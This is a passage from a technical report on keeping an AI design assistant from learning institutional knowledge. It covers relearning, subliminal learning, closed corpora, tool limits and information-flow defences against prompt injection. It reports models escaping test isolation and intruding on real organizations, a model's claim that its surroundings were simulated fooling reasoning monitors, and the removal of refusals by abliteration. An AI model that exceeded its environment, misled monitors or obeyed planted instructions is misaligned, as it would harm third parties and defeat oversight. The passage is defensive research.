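Talkie's records contained an estimated 1.4 billion tokens, more than four times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used for biology. The estimate assumes that the records were as long as those in *mini-coder*, a similar project that used 400,000 repair records containing about 5.5 billion tokens.

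A more striking claim lacks good support. PulseAugur's *Vintage AI trained on 1930s data learns to code* reports that talkie fixed a bug in xarray, a Python library, after training on only 250 examples. A language model wrote this summary from a single Chinese article, and the result appears in neither of ricdomolm's model descriptions. Even if it is true, one fixed bug is weak evidence of coding ability unless we know how many attempts failed. The model might have solved an unusually easy problem or copied a pattern from its examples.

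### Separate facts and general skills

Further training restored filtered biology knowledge after 92 million tokens in an experiment by Shilov and colleagues, but 305 million tokens did not restore it in one by O'Brien and colleagues. The results differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Shilov and colleagues measured how well a model predicted biology articles, which can improve as the model learns the subject's vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested particular facts, which a model can learn only from text that contains them. Shilov and colleagues' model was also smaller and had less to recover, because the unfiltered model it had to match knew less biology.

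How much further training restores also depends on the kind of knowledge. A paper about one virus may not help with a question about another, so a thousand separate facts may require a thousand passages. In software repair, nearly every record involves the same few operations, such as finding the faulty line, changing it and running the tests again, so practice on one bug helps with the next. This may be why talkie's scores approached its twin's, although the low scores make this uncertain.

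Institutional knowledge includes both general concepts and specific facts. Prices, permits and contracts recur across documents much as repair operations do, so further training would probably teach these concepts fairly quickly. This is unfortunate for the developer, because the exclusion depends mainly on keeping the concepts out. Spending limits and the names of offices are more like the biology facts, and the assistant would learn only those that appear in its new training text.

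A customer's archive of 4,000 project files, each with 5,000 tokens of contracts and correspondence, would supply 20 million tokens about institutions. That is more than the unlearned biology model needed to catch up, but less than a quarter of what the filtered models needed. These thresholds come from a tiny model and a different subject, so they are only a rough guide. They suggest that ordinary customization could undo unlearning completely, while a filtered model would learn the customer's usual procedures but still lack much other knowledge about institutions.

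Training an unlearned assistant on some institutional concepts and asking about others would not reliably show whether it had kept its knowledge of institutions, because the concepts explain one another. A model that learns what a permit is can work out much of what a license is, even if it had kept no knowledge of licenses. Deeb and Roger acknowledge the same difficulty with skills such as programming, which they could not easily divide into independent parts. Training on unrelated text would be a better test. If a few more textbooks on fluid mechanics improved the assistant's answers about contracts, its weights would almost certainly have contained knowledge of contracts before that training.

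## Who can change the weights after training

Whether an assistant receives such training depends on who has a copy of its weights. If the developer keeps them on its own servers, customers can use the model but only the developer can retrain it. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism from the US military academy at West Point, points out that this developer can also restrict or withdraw the model and see who uses it and for what. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can retrain the model, and nobody can recall it.

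The pump assistant's weights could change in five ways:

| Route | Who controls it | What enters | Who could inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | Anyone with a copy | Anything | Only the person doing the training |
| Fine-tuning service | The customer picks the data and the service runs the training | Project files, sample answers | The customer and the service |
| Periodic retraining | The developer | Conversations, attachments, corrections | The developer, as far as its privacy agreements allow |
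| Reinforcement learning from live feedback | The developer | Acceptances, rejections, test results | The developer, who often sees the result without the reason |
| Updates during use | Whoever runs the model | The current request, or text the model has just written | Whoever runs the model, if the software keeps a log |

Reinforcement learning can teach the assistant about a client without any text about institutions. The developer gives each design a reward r, such as 1 if the client accepts it and 0 if not. A simple version of the method then changes the weights θ by

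Δθ = η (r − b) ∇ log p(design | request),

where η sets the size of the step, b is the average reward, and the last term is the direction that makes the design more likely. Designs that do better than average become more likely, and the rest less so. If the client keeps rejecting pumps above $700, the assistant will propose fewer of them. Someone who inspects the training data will find only designs and scores.

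Updates during use are harder to oversee because they can happen with every request. In test-time training, the software runs a few training steps on the text in the request before the model answers, and may restore the old weights afterwards. A self-adapting model generates its own training examples from what it has read. If the pump assistant turned a call for tenders into twenty questions and answers and trained on them, the client's approval rules could be in its weights before anyone checked the examples.

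### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot tried to weaken a model's ability to exploit software flaws before publishing the model's weights. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot had noticed that its models were getting better at this as it scaled up the later stages of training, although it had not set out to teach it. It traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both when training Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

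Moonshot measured the effect of the removal on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33 percent. The removal doubled the failure rate, but the released model kept 48 of the 57.5 percentage points that the other version gained over K3.

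The small effect is not surprising. A model learns a lot about how software fails from ordinary programming practice. Moonshot's site, Kimi, also describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, so the removal probably did not reach K3's original training data. A developer who removed material about institutions from only the later stages of the pump assistant's training would likewise leave in place whatever the assistant had already learned about them.

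Moonshot published the weights in November. No one appears to have published a test of whether further training restores the missing 9.5 points. An outsider would find this hard to measure because the benchmark is internal and Moonshot released only one of the two versions. An attacker may not need to restore those points. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the released model matched Anthropic's June model on three simulated computer networks, though neither model completed the institute's hardest one.

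The model's size is less of an obstacle to retraining than it seems. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. But Thinking Machines rents out training on K3.1 Pro for about $32 per million tokens, so one pass through a 20-million-token archive costs about $640. Thinking Machines decides what to screen, and Moonshot has no part in it.

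People who download models also remove other restrictions. Removing a model's ability to refuse is common enough to have a name, "abliteration". *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a case that concerns a public institution. An open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs in China. Developers distilled a second model from it by training on its outputs, and the second model answered that the evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in such camps. The case covers only one question, and the second model may have contained information about the camps before the distillation.

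### What a customer's files would teach

A customer can teach the assistant about institutions without meaning to. For example, an engineering firm might fine-tune it on files from 4,000 past projects for one district so that its reports follow the firm's style. The training adjusts the model to predict every word in those files, including the cover letters and signatures. If each file contains a 60-token block with the client's name, a budget code and the names of the officials who signed, the training data includes 240,000 tokens of nearly identical text. The model will probably learn this block sooner than anything about hydraulics, because repeated text is easy to predict.

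Even if the firm left out the letters and trained the assistant only on finished designs, the assistant could learn to avoid council votes. Suppose every order above $10,000 carries the number of a council resolution, and the firm's engineers often split large orders into two of $9,800. The assistant could learn to add the number to orders above $10,000 and to split some large orders to stay below that price. It would not know what a council is, and it might fail every exam question about purchasing rules.

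Periodic retraining on many customers' records would have a broader effect. Even if the developer removed every name and spending limit, the system would still learn the general concepts that recur in the records.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Inspecting training data helps only if a reader can see in a text what a model will learn from it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a case where this isn't possible, which they called subliminal learning. They told a model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then filtered out everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the same model on the lists. The second copy developed a preference for owls.

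Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarize the theory behind this, which depends on the two models starting from the same weights. A simplified version takes only a few lines. Suppose the teacher's weights have moved a small distance Δ from the shared starting point. On any input, the outputs of teacher and student then differ by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how each weight affects the output. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

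Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0.

To this approximation, the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. The result does not show how far the student moves or which of the teacher's traits it picks up first.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small added set. Tang and colleagues did find it when they trained all 160 million weights of a model. They also found much weaker transfer between different models, which Cloud and colleagues had not found. Among students that showed a stronger preference than every control model, the median increase was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 points when they had different starting weights and had read their training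 data in a different order.

More complex traits can also pass from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained students on text unrelated to what the teacher had learned.

| What the teacher did | Training text | Comparison (%) | Student (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted letters correctly | Answers to ordinary instructions | 27.3, before training | 59.8 |
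| Answered in French if the prompt contained a female name | Number lists | 0.0, with male names | 23.5 |
| Cheated at chess | Number lists | 10.9, before training | 58.3 |

### Whether facts pass this way

The evidence on facts is more limited. Dubiński and colleagues came closest to testing arbitrary information when they trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, which no student model could have known from earlier training. The student's predictions explained 38 percent of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92 percent for the teacher and 27 percent for a simple linear formula. But the student had to be trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens. A student trained only on the teacher's text explained none of the variation, although it learned to answer with four whole numbers.

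*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used teachers trained on benchmark questions. Every student, including those trained only on the teacher's number lists, improved on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The students may have acquired facts, or they may have become better at choosing among the options, a problem that Feng and colleagues also found in relearning tests. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) offers more direct evidence, because its students learned some of the data that their teachers had memorized, even though the researchers had kept it out of the students' training. The information came through the teacher's output probabilities, and the study's only language model used synthetic data.

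A student may also inherit a subject without its details. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students picked up the teacher's concept, such as cats, but showed little sign of whether the teacher loved or hated them. By analogy, a student might mention permits more often without knowing who issues them. No experiment has clearly shown that a fact like a district's spending limit can pass from one language model to another through ordinary text about something else.

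The pump assistant would be most exposed if its developer customized a copy for one client and then had that copy write engineering exercises for the next standard version, because the two would share the same starting weights. The subject of the exercises might weaken the effect. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), students trained on the teacher's answers to medical questions showed its preference in 34.3 percent of cases, compared with a baseline of 3.2 percent. This was substantially less than after training on its responses to random numbers or gibberish. Still, *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that distilled students can reveal which private records their teacher was trained on. The simplest precaution is to let only uncustomized models write training data.

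### Screening data and freezing weights

A fine-tuning service can screen a customer's files before training. Suppose 200 files state the district's spending limit and a screening program catches each statement with 95 percent probability. It will miss ten on average, and if its errors are independent, the chance that it catches all 200 is about 1 in 28,500. Someone who knows the figure can search for it and remove the statements the program missed, but doing this for every such fact would require knowing them all in advance. Screening also misses patterns that appear only across several files, such as the split orders.

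*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that filtering data by its meaning may also not be enough to control which traits a student model inherits from its teacher. According to Nief and colleagues, another team eliminated this transfer by ignoring the tokens on which the two models' predictions differ, but this requires access to both models. The signal can also be spread across the data. When Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's lists with random numbers that had the same frequencies, 40 to 92 percent of the transfer remained in one family of small models.

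Freezing the weights prevents all of this in the copies that the developer controls. An operator can check that nobody has changed the file by comparing its hash, a short code computed from the contents, with the original's. This check does not detect whether the software also loads a second file of added weights. While the weights are frozen, the developer can't correct a fault in how the assistant sizes bearings without releasing a new version. Freezing also doesn't stop the assistant from picking up knowledge of institutions from documents in its context or notes in a memory file.

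### Removable add-on weights

Fine-tuning can leave the original weights untouched and put everything new in a separate file. The most common method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, replaces a matrix of weights W₀ with

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where training changes only the two thin matrices B and A, r is their rank, and α scales their effect. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B and A together hold 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many. Deleting them restores the original model exactly, so a developer could keep one file per client and load it only for that client's work.

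While the file is loaded, however, the assistant has whatever knowledge the file contains, and the reports it writes remain after the file is deleted. Small files can also be unsafe. Dubiński and colleagues trained a single list of numbers, added at one layer, directly on the random network's outputs. It explained 39 percent of the variation, about as much as their student did. Lowering the rank does not reliably reduce subliminal learning either. Nief and colleagues found the strongest transfer at rank 8 for cats and at rank 64 for eagles.

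### Testing after every update

A developer can repeat the closed-book tests after each update and reject any version whose score rises. Small changes are hard to detect this way. Suppose the assistant learns 5 percent of the facts on a four-option test from an update and guesses the rest. Its expected score rises from 25 to 28.75 percent. With 100 questions, luck typically moves the score by about 4.3 points. The test needs about 530 questions for the expected rise to be twice the typical effect of luck.

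The questions also have to cover what the update could have taught. A general exam on contract law would not reveal that the assistant has learned one district's spending limit, so the developer should also write questions from the customer's files. Some of these should ask for designs and prices instead of definitions, to catch habits like splitting orders.

Changes may appear only under certain conditions. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a model on number lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Every training prompt began with a standard instruction. When the test prompts began with the same instruction, the fine-tuned model mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of answers. Without any instruction, it did so in only 12.9 percent, close to the original model's 8.9 percent. The students that had learned to answer in French never did so when the prompt contained a male name or no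 name. A developer should therefore test the assistant with the instructions, file formats and client names it will be used with.

Testing a teacher model does not reliably show how its student will behave. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that expressed a preference at either the beginning or the end. The two groups of teachers were about equally biased, but those trained on documents with the preference at the beginning passed much less of the bias on to their students.

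Repeated testing can produce false confidence. If a bad update passes by luck one time in five and the developer keeps retraining until a version passes, there is a 67 percent chance that a bad one gets through within five attempts. Using new questions for the final check reduces this risk. For an assistant that updates its weights with every request, testing each version would take far longer than answering the request, so the practical option is to restore the tested weights after each answer.

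## Closed document collections and approved tool lists

Even with frozen weights, the pump assistant can learn about institutions from anything it reads. The simplest way to limit its reading is to let it retrieve only from a closed document collection and call only approved tools. Babcock and colleagues note that limiting what a contained system learns should be easier than ordinary secrecy, because its developers control all the information it learns from.

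### Building a closed corpus

The developer first chooses the sources. For the pump assistant, these might be textbooks on fluid mechanics, tables of material properties and datasheets for seals and bearings. A ready-made collection takes less work but usually covers far more. The experiments in *CORE* (2026) use a copy of the English Wikipedia from November 1, 2023, with 6,083,989 articles. Nobody can add to this copy, but it covers contracts, permits and prices, so a closed collection can still include information about institutions.

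The developer then screens the documents. Existing systems mostly screen for relevance and quality. *Medea*, a system for drug research, scores each paper for its topic and type of study. A paper on pump corrosion that includes a page about purchasing rules would pass a similar test, so the developer needs a separate filter for institutional content.

The developer then freezes the collection by storing a copy, giving it a version number and building the search index from that copy. Asai, He and colleagues (2024) did this in *OpenScholar* for 45 million open-access papers published up to October 2024. They split the papers into 250-word blocks and added the paper's title to each block, which produced 234 million searchable passages.

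The collection needs a procedure for adding new documents. If the assistant requests the datasheet for a new seal, for example, someone outside the system downloads it, deletes the price and the terms of sale, and has a colleague check the result before it enters the next version. If the reviewers reject a document, the assistant should get the same "not available" reply it gets for a document that doesn't exist. Otherwise, the pattern of rejections could reveal what the developer is trying to hide.

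Finally, the network has to block all traffic except to the document store and the approved tools. The surest method is to copy the corpus onto machines with no internet connection.

A developer can also test how much the assistant knows without the corpus. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes an experiment that removes every document supporting the answers and leaves only irrelevant or misleading ones. If an agent still answers correctly, it probably relied on its weights. The pump assistant's developer could remove every document that mentions permits and then ask the assistant about them.

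### What scientific assistants may read and call

Several scientific assistants already have restricted sources or tools, though most of them can read far more than the pump assistant should.

PaperQA2 answers questions from scientific papers. It can search for papers, extract evidence from them, follow their citations and write an answer. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, tested it on 248 multiple-choice questions about details in recent biology papers. It got 66.0 percent of all questions right, and 85.2 percent of those it chose to answer. People who had or were studying for a doctorate scored 67.7 and 73.8 percent on the same two measures. They had about a week and could use any online tool.

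OpenScholar combines the frozen collection with two live sources: abstracts from the academic search engine Semantic Scholar and a web search limited to academic sites. The model drafts an answer, criticizes it, retrieves more passages if necessary and revises the answer. When OpenScholar used OpenAI's GPT-4o, experts preferred its answers to those written by other experts in 70 percent of comparisons.

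*Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023) describes ChemCrow, which gives GPT-4 a list of 18 tools. They include general web search, chemistry software and a robotic laboratory, which ChemCrow used to make an insect repellent and three catalysts. Chemists preferred ChemCrow's answers to those of GPT-4 alone on the harder tasks, but GPT-4 alone did better on some easy ones, such as making paracetamol, which it could largely recall from training.

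*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes Coscientist, a system with only four commands: search the web, run Python code, read equipment documentation and run an experiment. In one test without internet access, the system still controlled a liquid-handling robot by using the robot's documentation. In another, it had to use a heating module released after GPT-4's training data ended. Its first command was incorrect, but it looked up the documentation and corrected the mistake. A pump assistant could likewise learn to use new equipment from a manual in its corpus.

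Google's similarly named Co-Scientist proposes research hypotheses. It can search the web, open databases and a private collection of papers that a scientist provides, according to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026). In one project, the researchers limited it to a list of 2,300 approved drugs. Even this list reflects an institution, because a drug is "approved" only once a regulator has allowed its sale.

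| System | What it may read | Other tools | Institutional content within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperQA2 | Scientific papers | Citation search | Journals, authors, funders |
| OpenScholar | Frozen papers, academic search | None | The same |
| ChemCrow | Papers, open web | Chemistry software, robotic laboratory | Prices, patents, export controls |
| Coscientist | Open web, equipment manuals | Python, laboratory robots | Anything on the public web |
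| Co-Scientist | Open web, databases, private files | Specialized AI models | Grant formats, experts to contact |

The developers chose these sources and tools to improve accuracy or safety, not to keep a model ignorant of institutions. They built on general models that had learned about institutions from the open web, which is still common practice. *Wekemo Bioincloud 2026*, a platform for biological data, combines a specialized knowledge base with general models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. A model with filtered training data would depend more on the explanations in the corpus.

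### Institutions in scientific papers

A corpus of only scientific papers would still contain a lot about institutions. The paper on ChemCrow lists its authors' universities and employers, and names Swiss and American funding agencies with their grant numbers. It also thanks a team at IBM for limited access to its platform, solely to carry out the syntheses in the paper. A model could learn from this that one group can control something, let another group use it, and restrict the purpose, which is much of what the model needs to understand a permit.

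Other papers mention payment. Asai and colleagues paid the experts who wrote their answers $35 to $40 each on average, and Skarlinski and colleagues offered $3 to $12 per question, depending on performance. Scientists also name their suppliers so that others can repeat their work. *Lignin-Based Adhesives for Various Packaging Applications*, a review of glues made from wood, gives the company and country behind several software products its authors used, and sometimes the city. Papers describe regulations too, such as the international lists of controlled chemicals in the ChemCrow paper.

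Software can already split a paper into sections, so a developer could automatically delete author lists, funding notes and acknowledgments. Other references to institutions are mixed in with technical content and are harder to remove. A trade name may be the only thing that identifies a material's exact composition. Replacing the manufacturer's name with "supplier 14" hides the company but still reveals that somebody supplies the material. A legal limit on lead in pump parts is easier to handle, because the developer can keep the number as a design requirement and leave out who set it.

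This is harder with large collections. OpenScholar's 234 million passages contain roughly 58.5 billion words, or about 78 billion tokens. Running them all through Kimi-K2.6 once would cost around $170,000 at the Thinking Machines price used earlier, though a small classifier would be much cheaper. If 1 percent of the passages discuss institutions and a filter catches 99 percent of those, it still misses 23,400. For a pump library of 2,000 documents, two reviewers could check everything by hand in about two months, at 20 minutes per document.

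A developer can keep some of the institutional information that helps with retrieval. OpenScholar uses citation counts to rank passages, whereas PaperQA2 adds the journal and citation count to the material its model reads. The pump assistant's search software could use such information for ranking without putting it in the model's context.

### Tools that reach beyond the list

An allowlist controls which tools the assistant may call, but not what those tools can reach. Coscientist's main model has only four commands, but its search command can give the system access to most of the public web. That command passes the request to a second language model, which searches Google, reads webpages and returns an answer. In the chemistry experiments, about half the pages the second model retrieved were from Wikipedia.

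A second model can also supply institutional knowledge without an internet connection, because its own weights contain it. ChemCrow's safety tool starts with data from PubChem, a public chemistry database. GPT-4 then writes a summary that covers whether the substance is a controlled chemical, and it may fill gaps from its own knowledge as long as it discloses this. Similarly, if the pump assistant's report-writing tool ran on an ordinary language model, that model might add a paragraph about permits.

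More ordinary tools can have the same problem:

- A tool for running code can download webpages unless its own network access is blocked.
- A translation site or web archive may return almost any page whose address it receives.
- An academic search engine may cover law and economics as well as engineering.
- A tool that asks the user for help can return whatever the user knows.

An assistant can also learn about institutions from the tool list itself, because a model usually receives the name and description of every tool before it starts work. ChemCrow has one tool that finds the lowest price for a molecule and another that checks whether somebody has patented it. The patent tool works without a web request and reports only whether a patent exists, but the model can still learn from its description that patents exist. A developer who wants to exclude the concept of a price would have to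 replace the price tool with, say, a score for how much of a material the design may use.

The developer has to trace everything that each tool can read or call, and do so again whenever the tool changes. Tools that calculate from fixed technical data are the easiest to approve. For other tools, the developer can also apply rules to each result before it reaches the assistant.

### Isolated tests that were connected to the internet

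A developer can specify all these restrictions correctly and still fail to enforce them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes security tests in which Claude models were supposed to attack fictional targets. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access. The models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the test environment, and they entered the real systems of three organizations.

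The earliest of these incidents took place in April, but neither company noticed the open connection until a review in July. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions either. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. Its first review had covered about 141,000 test runs but missed a set that also had internet access. A broader search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

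Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. They are therefore strong evidence that developers can wrongly believe an environment is isolated, though only weak evidence that isolation cannot work. Anthropic concludes that testing every possible connection beforehand and monitoring the logs during the tests would have helped. A similar mistake with the pump assistant might go unnoticed for longer, because reading a council's website harms nobody and looks like ordinary work.

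The logs should come from the network as well as from the model's account of what it is doing. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later tested monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed this case because they accepted that claim.

Isolation can also fail without a configuration mistake. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident from that summer, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so it is not an example of failed isolation.

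Babcock and colleagues found in 2017 that every major isolation product they examined had contained a critical flaw within the previous two years. They recommend using several different barriers, so that one flaw does not defeat them all. If two barriers each have a 2 percent chance of failing, and the failures are independent, both fail once in 2,500 cases. But a misunderstanding about whether the system should be online could disable both at once.

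### What the restriction costs

How much worse a system performs without web search depends on whether the task mainly requires reasoning or knowledge of what exists. Gottweis and colleagues tested the part of Co-Scientist that reviews hypotheses, with and without search. Without search, it gave already published ideas an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10. With search, it correctly lowered the average to 2.38. But search barely improved its ability to tell right from wrong answers on GPQA, a set of science questions. Its score there rose from 0.643 to 0.651, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without the web, the pump assistant might similarly calculate an impeller's shape but fail to find out that a better seal has come onto the market.

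A closed collection can recover part of what a model loses without search. When Asai and colleagues tested systems on 100 computer science questions that required several papers, GPT-4o scored 45.0 on its own and 52.4 with passages from a frozen collection. The full OpenScholar system, which uses live academic sources and repeated revisions, scored 57.7, while Perplexity Pro, a commercial search assistant, scored 40.0. These results suggest that restricted sources can work well when scientific papers contain the answers. They do not prove that academic sources are better than the open web, because OpenScholar and Perplexity Pro also differ in their models and methods.

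No published test appears to compare the same current model on the same engineering tasks with a closed corpus and with the open web. The closest is BrowseComp-Plus, the fixed-collection version of BrowseComp, which has 830 questions and about 100,000 documents. *CAFE* (2026) explains that a changing web makes it difficult to compare systems fairly. But *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) required the collection to contain complete evidence for every question, so the test does not measure what happens when a document is missing. Even with all the evidence available, Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old model, answered only 4.4 percent of the questions correctly, and 7.7 percent after the training that *CAFE* describes.

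In ordinary use, the developer has to build the corpus before anyone knows the questions, and small gaps add up, as search errors do. If a corpus has 98 percent of the facts the assistant will need and the gaps are independent, it has about a 67 percent chance of containing all 20 facts that a task requires. The chance is higher if the gaps occur together, as when a manufacturer's whole new product line is missing.

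Freezing a collection makes such gaps more common over time. The collection in Asai and colleagues' main experiments ended in January 2023, but they collected their computer science and multi-field questions in 2024. Some experts who judged the answers complained of outdated papers, even though the full system could also search live sources. More frequent updates would help but would require more screening. *Speak to a Protein* describes Kosmos, a research system that reads thousands of papers for a single task, far more than people could check while it works.

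Inconvenience can also undermine the restriction. Babcock and colleagues warn that researchers may disable an important safeguard if it gets in the way of their work. An engineer who has to wait two days for a datasheet to be added to the collection may paste the supplier's whole webpage into the prompt, including the price, warranty and delivery terms. Unless the developer also cleans what users submit, a process that adds a cleaned datasheet within an hour may keep out more institutional knowledge than a stricter process that takes two days.

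## Tracking and limiting what tool outputs reach the model

A closed collection works well for questions that textbooks and datasheets can answer. Other questions depend on facts that change every week, such as whether anyone has a certain bearing in stock. A supplier database has the answer, but also contains prices, contract terms and company names. The developer could let separate software read the database and pass on only what the design requires. Information-flow control is one way to enforce this. It labels data by origin or sensitivity and applies rules about where data with each label may go.

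### Labels that follow the data

Dorothy Denning formalized information-flow control mathematically in her 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. Every piece of data belongs to a security class, and A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B. In one of Denning's examples, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records, and each class is a set of these subjects. Medical information may flow only into files whose class includes "medical". When a program combines data from classes A and B, the result belongs to A ⊕ B, the least restricted class that both may flow into. A report based on medical and financial records therefore belongs to a class that includes both subjects, and it cannot flow into a file whose class includes only "medical".

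The pump assistant's developer could label data as technical or institutional. Technical data may flow anywhere, but institutional data may flow only into places labeled institutional. A bearing's load rating is technical and its price is institutional, so the rating divided by the price is also institutional, even though the result does not look like a price.

A program can also reveal information without copying it. Suppose b starts at 1 and a program runs the line "if a = 0 then b := 0". Anyone who then reads b learns whether a was 0, even if the program skipped the assignment. Denning calls this an implicit flow.

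The strictest goal is noninterference, which means that restricted inputs make no difference to unrestricted outputs. If x is a program's unrestricted input, and s and s′ are any two restricted inputs, its unrestricted output P has to satisfy

P(x, s) = P(x, s′).

A 1977 paper, *Certification of programs for secure information flow*, described how a compiler could prove that a program's nonconfidential results do not depend on confidential inputs. This property, called noninterference, would require the pump assistant to produce the same design whatever the supplier database contained. That would prevent the assistant from learning anything from the database, but it would also make the database useless for designing the pump.

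### Two models and a controller

Labels are hard to track inside a language model because each word of its output can depend on everything in its context. Under Denning's rule, one restricted sentence in the context makes every later output restricted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the result label explosion, in which every piece of data soon carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. Most current designs avoid this by keeping restricted text out of the main model's context.

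Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the work between two models. The aim was to stop prompt injection, in which a model mistakes text in an email or webpage for an instruction. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email:

1. A privileged model, which can use tools, requests the email.
2. The controller, an ordinary program, fetches the email and stores it under the name $VAR1. It gives the privileged model only that name.
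3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and writes one.
4. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2, and the privileged model tells it to display $VAR2 to the user.

The privileged model never reads the email or the summary. The only output Willison lets the quarantined model send back is a category from a fixed list, because the controller can check that the answer is on the list.

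This design is still vulnerable. If the task is to send Bob a document, the quarantined model may have to find Bob's address in meeting notes, and malicious text in the notes could make it return an attacker's address. Google DeepMind's CaMeL fixes this, as Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program, and a custom interpreter runs it and tags every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the tags record where a value came from and who may read it. If the address came from untrusted notes, the interpreter can block the email or ask the user.

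In CaMeL, the plan cannot depend on what the tools return, as Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, is more flexible. Its planning model can see any tool result whose label is no stricter than that of its context, and FIDES hides everything else in variables. The planning model can have a quarantined model answer a question about a variable in a fixed format. FIDES ranks these formats by how much information they can carry, from yes or no, to a choice from a list, to free text. The planning model can also read the whole variable, but its context then takes on the variable's label, and FIDES blocks any later action that requires a trusted context.

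### What the protection achieves and costs

The usual test is AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging software, with malicious instructions planted in the data. Costa and colleagues found that 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent using GPT-4o and none against FIDES. When they switched off the rules that block actions, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, because the planning model could then open a variable and continue as usual. The protection also reduced the share of banking tasks completed when nobody attacked, from 98.8 percent for the ordinary agent to 52.5 percent for FIDES.

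Papers differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent, but *Trident* (2026) measured a large loss. In Trident, a newer system, one model plans, a second reads untrusted text, and a third writes the security rules from trusted information alone. An ordinary program checks everything they produce. *Trident* also introduces ReplanInject, a set of 45 tasks, nearly all of which leave part of the plan to untrusted content. For example, one task is to carry out the requests in a caterer's email.

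| System, using GPT-4.1 | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack (%) | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded (%) | ReplanInject tasks completed under attack (%) | ReplanInject attacks that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 82.5 | 34.1 | 20.2 | 68.1 |
| CaMeL | 42.3 | 0.0 | 9.8 | 0.0 |
| FIDES | 25.8 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 0.1 |
| FIDES, user approves every request | 50.5 | 3.1 | 36.6 | 6.5 |
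| Trident, user approves every request | 68.0 | 0.1 | 54.2 | 4.1 |

A user who rejected every request showing the attacker's action would have stopped all the ReplanInject attacks on the last two systems. CaMeL did badly on ReplanInject because it writes its program before it reads the content that determines what the program should do.

Better models lose less performance when these protections are added. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, FIDES with approvals completed 84.5 percent of the AgentDojo tasks, close to the unprotected agent's 86.6 percent. The Trident team avoided the newest models because those models resist most planted instructions even without protection. Telling the planning model about the rules also helps reduce approvals. Kolluri and colleagues did this in Prudentia, a version of FIDES, and cut the number of approvals that o4-mini needed across its completed tasks from 36.8 to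 19.2. Prudentia completed 73.2 percent of all tasks, compared with 75.7 percent for FIDES.

### The planning model as the restricted recipient

These systems keep untrusted text from steering an agent's actions, or keep secrets from leaking. They can do this even when the agent reads the text or knows the secrets. An office agent may read a price list as long as it does not obey instructions hidden there or send the list to a competitor. For the pump assistant, however, the exclusion fails once the price list is in its context, even if it never acts on a price. The developer therefore has to treat the planning model itself as a recipient without clearance to see prices.

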